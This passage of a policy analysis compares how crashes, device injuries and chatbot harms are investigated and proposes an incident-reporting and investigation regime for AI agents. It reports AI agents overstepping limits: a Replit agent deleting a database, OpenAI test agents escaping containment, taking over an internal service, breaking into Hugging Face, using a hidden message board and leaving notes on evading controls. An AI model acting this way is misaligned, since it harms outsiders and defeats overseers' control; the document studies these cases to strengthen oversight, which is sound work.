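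| Cruise in San Francisco | Serious | None by Cruise staff | Vehicles (1966) | State permits | Little; Cruise held the key video | NHTSA, California, prosecutors, a law firm |
| Waymo and school buses | None | Remote assistant, in one incident | Vehicles (1966) | None that the school district held | Bus cameras | NHTSA and NTSB |
| TruDi surgical guidance | Strokes, according to two lawsuits | Surgeon moved the instruments | Medical devices (1976) | FDA authorisation | Patients' scans, hospital records | Courts; the FDA collects reports |
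| Delivery robot in Arizona | Yes, according to a lawsuit | None known | None clearly | Depends on the state and city | Victim's account | A court |
| Adam Raine | Death | His own decisions | None | None | Chats on his devices | A court |
| Replit | None | None | None | None | Customer's screenshots | Replit |
| Hugging Face | None | None | None | None | Hugging Face's server records | OpenAI, three outside researchers, then state and federal authorities |

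Eight cases cannot prove what produced the difference, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

### Injury and causation

NHTSA began investigating Waymo's conduct around school buses although nobody had been hurt, and the NTSB opened its own inquiry three months later. Adam Raine's death led to no safety investigation. An injury is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety investigation, although it does affect priorities. For example, NHTSA's deadlines are shorter for serious crashes.

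In a crash, both the injury and the machine are visible. Police who came to the scene in Tempe found a car covered in sensors. A suicide is just as evident, but nobody has a reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved until a friend or parent reads the messages.

A collision also has a short physical chain of causes, whereas a chatbot contributes to a suicide only through the decisions of the person who reads its words. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that many factors influence suicides, so courts have to examine causation case by case. But people also made decisions in several cases that came under safety law. The NTSB named the Tempe operator's inattention as the probable cause and still examined Uber's software and management. Replit's agent deleted a database with no human decision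 in between, yet no law required an investigation.

How much an investigation can establish depends more on how easily the cause can be tested. Volvo could simulate the Tempe crash 20 times with small changes, but nobody can test how the last months of a person's life would have gone with a different chatbot.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) suggests how courts could handle this problem. People choose what a model is trained to achieve, which data it learns from, how a company deploys it and whether anyone watches for harm afterwards. Hilbert would trace these decisions and divide responsibility according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the result was. That could help a judge apportion damages, but it would help an engineer less, because a decision to train a model to predict the next word is too remote to explain one dangerous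 reply.

### Product, service or speech

NHTSA regulates motor vehicles, and the FDA regulates devices that their makers intend for medical use. Sophie Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist, but OpenAI offered it as a general assistant, so the FDA's reporting rules for medical devices did not apply.

Without such a statute, families turn to the courts, where a company can argue that a law such as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects it from the claim altogether. The Congressional Research Service explains that Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. For example, if someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook.

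Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own replies. A company could argue that its model only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters that this argument should fail if the false information did not exist until the chatbot produced it. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer also think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not use it as a defence in the Setzer case.

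No court had ruled on the question by October 2025, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). Two rulings in March 2026 about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook suggested that a Section 230 defence may depend on whether the company's AI helped write the content. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that Meta lost the defence in the case where its AI had allegedly helped write the ads, but kept it in the case where the plaintiffs complained about how its algorithm had spread them.

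A witness urged the Senate Commerce Committee to support a bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin stating that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. The witness thought Section 230 was already clear on this, but warned that courts had applied the law beyond its text before.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's design choices instead of its content. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles accepted such claims within 24 hours of each other, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026). In the Los Angeles case, the judge had ruled that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not product choices such as beauty filters and poor age checks.

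In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, relied on a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but courts generally don't apply it to ideas or words. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service and that its output was protected speech. Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, including its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech.

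Law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. He argues that strings of words are plainly speech, that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot without discussing what it says. He is right that it is hard to separate a chatbot's design from what it says. If a chatbot flatters a suicidal teenager, the flattery is both a design failure and a series of sentences. He also argues that the Constitution prevents the government from requiring age checks online, but that argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

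The free-speech group FIRE urged a higher court to review the decision immediately. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, had told Conway that a model's output should not count as speech because it lacks human intent. Hilbert's argument is hard to reconcile with this, since a company could reply that if human intentions shape everything a chatbot writes, its words are partly the company's own expression. But making that claim would make it harder for the company to invoke Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were the platform's own expression and therefore fell outside Section 230.

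The Garcia case settled in January 2026, before a higher court could resolve these questions. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI has since called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated California cases, a description that could decide the product claims if the court accepts it. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google makes a similar argument about its chatbot in a father's suit over his son's suicide (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

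The European Union has avoided much of this dispute through a 2024 directive that defines software as a product. The directive also lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Even when a claim survives, the court may not find out why the model failed. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise. The court could decide that without knowing what caused the false statement. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over a chatbot's false accusations and alleges that Google deliberately built in a bias against him. He says he learned this from the chatbot's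 output. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, as the Replit case showed, but the judge refused to dismiss the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

Agents raise a different legal question. In a ruling that Techdirt discussed in August 2026, a federal appeals court said that under the main US hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Courts still have to work out which person, and that will be hard in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where nobody had told the agents to break in.

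These disputes affect who can sue and therefore who can use a court to obtain evidence. NHTSA can collect a crash report without settling any of them. Waymo had to report the Santa Monica collision whether or not the girl's family had a claim against the company.

### Permission and evidence

California could suspend Cruise 22 days after the crash because Cruise needed state permits. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission, but the state controlled the roads and stopped Uber's tests eight days after its crash. OpenAI needs no comparable permission to offer ChatGPT, so a state that wants to restrict it usually has to go to court.

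However, carmakers in the United States do not need federal approval before they sell an ordinary car. They certify their own cars as meeting the safety standards, but must still recall those with a safety defect. The need for permission therefore explains how quickly an authority can stop a company, but not why the company has to report crashes or fix defects.

Evidence from outside the company can reveal that something happened, as the bus cameras did in Austin, and it can expose errors in the company's account. But investigators have also depended on records that only the companies held, such as Cruise's full video and Uber's software logs. Officials got them because they had the authority to ask and the companies had strong reasons to comply.

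Chat logs are no harder to hand over than driving logs. In April 2026, a judge set a deadline for OpenAI to give the chats of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend to her lawyers, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government. But she already knew what she was looking for, and people outside the company can't ask for the log of a harm they haven't noticed.

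### Agencies that grew out of disasters

American safety agencies owe much of their power to past disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1976 it extended the FDA's powers over medical devices after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield injured many women.

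A 1935 plane crash in Missouri showed early on why it matters who investigates an accident. The crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and the federal Bureau of Air Commerce investigated and faulted the airline. But the bureau also ran the navigation aids that pilots relied on, and a Senate committee later faulted the bureau itself.

Congress passed the vehicle safety law in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. In 2000, after investigators linked failures of Firestone tyres to more than 100 deaths, Congress required vehicle and tyre makers to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) dates chatbots back roughly 60 years, which makes them about as old as the 1966 law. But for most of that time they could do little harm, and no disaster led Congress to create an agency for them.

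Federal oversight of self-driving cars was also voluntary at first. From 2016 the federal government issued guidance for developers and encouraged the safety self-assessments that the NTSB later asked NHTSA to make compulsory. In 2017 the House passed a bill on self-driving cars, but the Senate did not. NHTSA was still able to make crash reporting compulsory in June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, because existing law let it demand information from companies.

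Ending the voluntary period would be harder for chatbots. The FTC can order companies to answer questions, but no federal agency has the job of collecting reports of chatbot harm and supervising repairs. Wei and Heim (2025) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Britain's Online Safety Act now applies to generative AI services, though until recently general-purpose assistants fell outside its narrow definitions.

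### How the explanations combine

Comparing TruDi with the delivery robot separates these explanations better than comparing a car with a chatbot. Like a chatbot, TruDi displays information on a screen, and a person, in this case a surgeon, decides what to do with it. But its manufacturer must report suspected injuries because TruDi is legally a medical device. The delivery robot allegedly knocked a woman down in the street, yet no general federal law required its operator to report that.

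Legal category is the most important reason for the difference. Congress gave agencies power over particular kinds of object after those objects had killed people, so a new technology falls under an existing agency only if it fits an old definition. A robotaxi is a motor vehicle, so it came under a law written decades before anyone could build one. The system for cars is also faster and more reliable because companies need permission to operate and some of the evidence comes from outside the company. Injuries put pressure on officials to act, and findings are less certain when a long chain of causes leads to the harm.

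A safety law does not guarantee that anyone will investigate the causes of harm, though. The FDA collects reports about TruDi, but no agency like the NTSB investigates the injuries.

Causation and free speech may also matter indirectly, because they give legislators reasons, some of them good, not to create a new category for chatbots.

### The case for treating chatbots more lightly

A reporting rule that worked for robotaxis could produce an unmanageable number of reports if applied to chatbot conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is about 630,000 people and two million messages a week. If each message required a report that took two hours, as NHTSA's crash reports do, the work would occupy about 100,000 full-time staff, and most of the reports would describe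 no harm caused by the chatbot.

It is also hard to say what a report should cover. A crash has a time and a place, but a chatbot might make somebody more dependent, more deluded or worse informed over several months. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident. Hilbert cites an analysis of 151 audits in which roughly 8 to 10 per cent of algorithmic recommendations were "potentially harmful", and compares this with defect rates that trigger oversight of food and drugs. The comparison is weak because "potentially harmful" is a much looser term than "contaminated".

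People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. Someone who objects to a contractor reading their messages will probably object more to a government official doing so, because the official may have the power to punish them.

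Free speech is the most serious concern. AEI's article argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, so most injury claims would fail unless plaintiffs could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. Requiring companies to report information can also raise constitutional problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A company that feared investigation might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which could leave some people with nobody to talk to.

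These are good arguments against reporting every worrying conversation but weaker ones against investigating a small number of serious harms. NHTSA does not ask for a report each time a robotaxi brakes hard, and the NTSB investigates only a few crashes out of millions. Requiring reports only when someone dies or is hospitalized would produce far fewer reports, although companies would often depend on relatives to tell them about these cases.

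Regulators already deal with harms that are diffuse or that arise through effects on a person's mind. Pesticides can hurt people far from the farm, and Wei and Heim describe a network for reporting such harms that includes farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several federal agencies. In 2004 the FDA reviewed 24 trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and teenagers. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but about 4 per cent of those who took the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those who took a placebo. The agency required its strongest warning on the drugs, though it could not tell which individual cases the drugs had caused. Pooling cases can identify a risk without settling how to respond to it, and some researchers think the warning also kept depressed teenagers from getting treatment.

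Conversations still lose their privacy when these cases are left to the courts, because opposing lawyers read them. OpenAI also asked the Raines for a list of people at their son's memorial. An investigator bound by confidentiality could need less private information than the lawyers do.

The constitutional question remains open, but a duty to report a user's death and which version of the model they had used is less like compelled opinion than the rules that X challenged. A no-blame report would also not restrict what a chatbot can write. It could still make companies more cautious, so investigators would need to look for harm from refusals as well as from dangerous replies.

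Most of this defence doesn't apply to agents. A deleted database or a break-in is a definite event that usually leaves technical records, and few people would call a command to erase a customer's data an idea that anyone has a right to hear. Privacy is still a problem, but the customer who lost the data may ask someone to read the agent's log.

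## What an investigation regime for AI agents would need

An agent's failure usually happens at a definite time and leaves a technical record, so investigators could study it much as they study a crash. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for doing so. Other researchers and members of Congress have proposed many of the same measures. Aviation has used most of them for decades, but each one raises new problems when applied to software agents.

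### What companies would have to report

GovAI wants developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board in an internal test weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena expect internal use to matter more over time, because developers are the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards.

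Some proposals would require companies to report events likely to change outsiders' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. But a company could claim that it had expected an event. An engineer on night duty needs a simpler rule, such as reporting any agent that enters a system without authorisation, evades monitoring or destroys data without permission, even if nobody is harmed. The rule should also cover companies that build agents on someone else's model. The new state laws would not have applied to Replit, because it did not develop frontier models.

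The main objection to reporting near misses is the number of reports. A summary of the study by Wei and Heim puts near misses at 300 times the number of harmful events. It also cites hospital studies in which 82 per cent of safety events injured nobody, which is four or five harmless events for each injury. The ratio evidently depends on what counts as a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues add the unsolved problem of whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. For a regulator, a single report on all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would be more useful than 700 reports. Companies could report minor near misses together every few months, and the regulator could stop collecting reports in categories it already understood.

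Companies will also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. Aviation deals with this by collecting reports from several sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the federal database. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents. For agents, this combination would let Replit's customers, Hugging Face or a developer's own employees file reports.

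### A short notice, then a fuller report

Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send only a simple notice at first if a detailed report would interfere with stopping the harm. The company would send a thorough report once the event was over or when officials asked for it. Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act also provides for an initial report and later supplements, according to Moran's office.

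The notice could fit on one page and state what the agent did, which model it used, who was affected and whether the activity had stopped. Early reports are often wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the breach was, so companies could mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues mention this approach for dates. The law should penalise a company for hiding a fact or failing to correct an error, but not for an honest mistake on the first day.

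Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions may produce uninformative reports, so the fuller report should answer a fixed list of questions. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face breach would be a good start: how hard was the test environment to escape, what incentives did the agents have, how long did OpenAI take to notice, had it seen anything similar before, and how did it plan to restart testing? A truthful answer about earlier incidents would have revealed the warnings of May and June well before OpenAI published them in late August.

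### Preserving evidence and tracing agents

GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. A bill backed by Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The duty to preserve data should start with the first alert, because a company may overwrite its logs or change the model before anyone decides whether the event is reportable.

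Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve not only transcripts and model versions but also records of changes to safeguards, the risks they knowingly accepted and who approved their decisions. Such records could help explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The main objection to keeping these records is privacy. Replacing names with codes does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes still identify people. A company could instead preserve only the records around an incident and restrict who may open them. Privacy is also less of a concern in internal tests, which usually involve few customer conversations.

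Investigators must also find out whose agent it was. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events during the break-in but could not tell which model was responsible, according to *The five-day gap*, an article on the lessons for law firms. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents. One option is a digital identifier that links each agent to its operator. However, an agent using a stolen account could avoid showing the identifier, and a register of everyone's agents would create a privacy risk.

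A matching service would avoid some of these problems. Hugging Face could have given an investigating body the network addresses, files and stolen credentials linked to the attack, and the body could have asked the major developers to search their logs for them. Developers would not have to hand over customer records unless they found a match. Requests would have to go through the investigating body, because companies could otherwise use them to try to learn a competitor's secrets.

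### Access to staff, records and the model

Someone investigating an agent would need subpoena power like the NTSB's, and would also need to search the developer's logs directly and run the preserved model under different conditions. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach could not search those logs or run that model.

Investigators could help to protect trade secrets by working on the company's premises, as the outside researchers did. A harder problem is that a model that escaped from one test might escape from the investigators' test too. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Because even the UK institute, a government body that specialises in testing AI, had such a failure, investigators should not assume their own precautions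 would be enough. They would need stronger isolation than the original test had, and for some models they might have to rely on the logs instead of running the model again.

The government would also struggle to hire enough experts. Aviation law offers one solution, a "special board of inquiry" that includes members of the public. The public members must have relevant training and experience, and no financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident. The board has the same powers as the NTSB, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, which reproduces the relevant part of the US Code. A similar arrangement for AI could give outside researchers the power to demand evidence, a power they lacked at OpenAI.

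### Independence in funding, scope and publication

The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms, according to the agency. Fixed terms partly protect them from political pressure, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

An investigator should get its money from Congress or from a fee that the law sets for all large developers. It also should not get its tools from the company under investigation, unlike the outside researchers, who used tools that OpenAI supplied.

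Investigators must also be free to follow the evidence. Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes on getting around the company's controls, apparently for future versions of itself. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether either was connected to the breach. An independent investigator could have pursued both, but the outside researchers had agreed to narrower terms. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of that inquiry "terrifying". The word is harsh on the researchers, who stated those limits openly, and better describes the lack of any other inquiry ready to proceed.

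The investigators, not the company, should decide what to publish. They could hear the company's objections and then state what kind of information they had left out and why. Even careful publication carries risks. The law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit recordings, but in May 2026 the board found that people had used AI to reconstruct audio from images it had published about the crash of UPS flight 2976. It temporarily withdrew public documents from thousands of investigations, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). A redacted transcript might similarly contain enough information for another AI model to reconstruct an attack.

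### Protecting people who report problems

Pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. This protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*.

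GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for AI developers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The objection is that a company could escape the consequences of bad conduct by reporting it. Wei and Heim explain that a single system rarely succeeds at both producing safety lessons and holding companies responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer information. The two aims may therefore need separate systems.

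The exceptions in aviation suggest which incidents a company could report in exchange for protection from fines. OpenAI could have received that protection if it had promptly reported the message board in May, when no outsider was known to have been harmed. The break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify. A no-blame report on the break-in could still be inadmissible in damages suits, as NTSB reports are, but Hugging Face could sue using the underlying facts.

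Employees should be able to report directly to the investigating body without telling their employer, and the law should forbid retaliation for sharing relevant records with it. Such rules would at least have made clear what the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed were allowed to share.

### Checking that the remedy worked

GovAI wants developers to plan fixes for failures, someone to check that they carry out the plans, and other companies to learn from the failures. NTSB recommendations come with no guarantee of follow-through, and NHTSA left the two it received after the Tempe crash unfulfilled for years. When investigators recommend a change, an AI regulator should have to order it or publish its reasons for refusing.

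To check that a remedy works for an agent, the tester would run the task that led to the failure many times with the remedy in place. The tester should vary the task, because a developer might otherwise train the model to pass a known test. Successful runs cannot rule out a recurrence, so the regulator should keep watching for reports of similar failures.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Talk of "rogue AI" can indeed distract from ordinary decisions, such as resuming a test after agents had taken over an internal service. This is a reason to investigate before choosing a remedy.

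### Who should investigate?

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts wanted a new federal investigative agency because "luck is no substitute for the law". Congress could create an independent board like the NTSB, place investigators inside a regulator, or set up a review panel that relies on companies to cooperate.

| Model | Access to evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
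|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board, like the NTSB | Can compel it | Can examine the regulator as well as the company | Cannot order a remedy |
| Unit inside a regulator | Depends on the law; usually can compel it | Can act quickly on what it learns | May have to judge its own agency's decisions |
| Review panel without subpoena power | Depends on cooperation | Quick to set up, with experts from industry | Companies can refuse, and a new administration can close it |

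The United States has already tried a review panel for cybersecurity. After a 2021 order from President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts. Its best-known review examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read senior US officials' email in 2023. The board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated. In April 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

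The panel's repeated questions also got Microsoft to correct its published explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft had realised after publication that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. A panel without subpoena power can therefore achieve a good deal when a company cooperates, though neither Microsoft nor the panel established how the hackers had obtained the key.

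In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the panel's members, who had been reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and never published their findings. The Biden administration had asked Congress to make the panel permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress had not done so. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that members of both parties proposed a new board for cybersecurity and AI in November 2026. A board established by law would be harder to abolish than one that depended on a president's order.

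The main AI bills in Congress would strengthen regulators instead. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the version introduced in July, would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

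A regulator with these powers could stop a dangerous test while investigators were still working, which the NTSB could not do. But it might also have to investigate its own decisions. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the same official would receive incident reports and license the private organisations that check developers' safety, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). If one of those organisations overlooked a fault, the official would have to ask whether licensing it had been a mistake. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models, so if an agent escaped during one of their tests, the regulator would be investigating its own staff.

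The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's compromise for self-driving cars, provides for the transport secretary to appoint statutory inspectors who can enter premises and demand evidence. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame. Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators already work within the Department for Transport but reach their own conclusions, so investigators can be independent without a separate agency. However, the new inspectors will cover only self-driving vehicles, and the department also helps authorise them for use on the road.

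For AI agents in the United States, a regulator could receive incident reports and order urgent changes, while a small independent board with subpoena power investigated the most serious cases. The board would cost more than a unit inside the regulator, and the two bodies might ask a company for the same records. But the regulator's actions would be part of many of these cases, so someone else should be able to examine them. If Congress will not create a permanent board, it could require a special board of inquiry whenever the regulator's decisions may have contributed to the harm.

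### The Hugging Face breach under such a regime

The table lists real events and hypothetical responses to them, assuming that such a system had existed in May 2026 and had required a first notice within 72 hours and a fuller report within 30 days.

| Date | What happened | Response under the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI sends a first notice and preserves the transcripts and model |
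| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board in the same kind of test, which continues | A second notice prompts a preliminary inquiry |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | The regulator asks why it is safe to resume, and can order a pause |
| 11 to 16 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then discloses the attack | Hugging Face sends in technical traces, and developers search their logs |
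| 20 to 21 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and discloses its role | The independent board opens a full investigation |

The first notice might have mattered most, even if nobody in government had acted on it. Someone senior at OpenAI would have had to sign it, so the leaders who handled the July incident would have been more likely to know about the message board. The regime would have created several chances to prevent the attack, but they could have been missed. The team that noticed the behaviour in May might not have recognised it as reportable, and the regulator might have accepted OpenAI's assurances in July.

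In the full investigation, OpenAI and Hugging Face would take part as parties, supplying technical staff to work under the board's direction. Investigators would search OpenAI's logs from May onwards and interview the people who let the test continue and the researchers who were waiting for its results. They could then run the preserved model in a more secure environment, removing the impossible tasks in some runs and adding a way to report problems in others. Comparing the number of escape attempts would show which change affected the model's behavior most.

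The board could publish the basic facts within about 40 days. OpenAI and the outside researchers took roughly that long to publish much longer reports. The final report might take a year or more, but the board should be able to issue urgent recommendations before then.

Six months after OpenAI made its changes, the regulator would test them. It could run new versions of the tasks and send the on-call staff a realistic, unannounced false alarm to see whether they followed OpenAI's new 30-minute rule. It would also send the lessons to other developers and ask whether their tests contained impossible tasks. When OpenAI told 100 outside organisations about other activity by its models, the board would decide whether to widen the investigation.

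### Sorting tens of thousands of reports

If AI agents caused 100 harmful incidents a year, and near misses were 300 times as common, the regulator could receive about 30,000 reports. It would have to sort them quickly and investigate only a few in full. The calculation below assumes that one in ten reports advances at each stage and that each staff member works 1,600 hours a year. The hours per case are also assumed.

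| Stage | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, with help from software | 30,000 | 0.25 | 7,500 | 4.7 |
| Check with the company | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 | 7.5 |
| Preliminary inquiry | 300 | 60 | 18,000 | 11.3 |
| Full investigation | 30 | 4,000 | 120,000 | 75 |
| Total | | | 157,500 | About 98 |

That is about a quarter of the NTSB's workforce, not counting managers, lawyers and computing costs. The NTSB has told Congress that it leads or supports investigations of more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents, though many need far less work than the Tempe crash did.

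Full investigations take up 76 per cent of the hours. If the number of reports doubled but the later stages did not grow, the regulator would need only about five more people. The burden on companies could be heavier. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours to write, and at that rate 30,000 reports would take 60,000 hours. This is another reason to let companies combine minor near misses in a single report.

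Missing a serious case is a bigger danger than having too few people to read the reports. Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 reports deserve a full investigation, and that staff correctly pass on 90 per cent of these at each of the three sorting stages. About 22 would get through all three stages. Staff would wrongly reject three at the first stage, and a supervisor who rechecked a random 1 per cent of the reports rejected there would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

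Staff would do better to compare reports, keeping the ones they reject and using software to search them again whenever a similar report arrives. They might reasonably have set aside a notice in May about agents using a message board, but a second notice in June about the same kind of test should have prompted them to reconsider the first.
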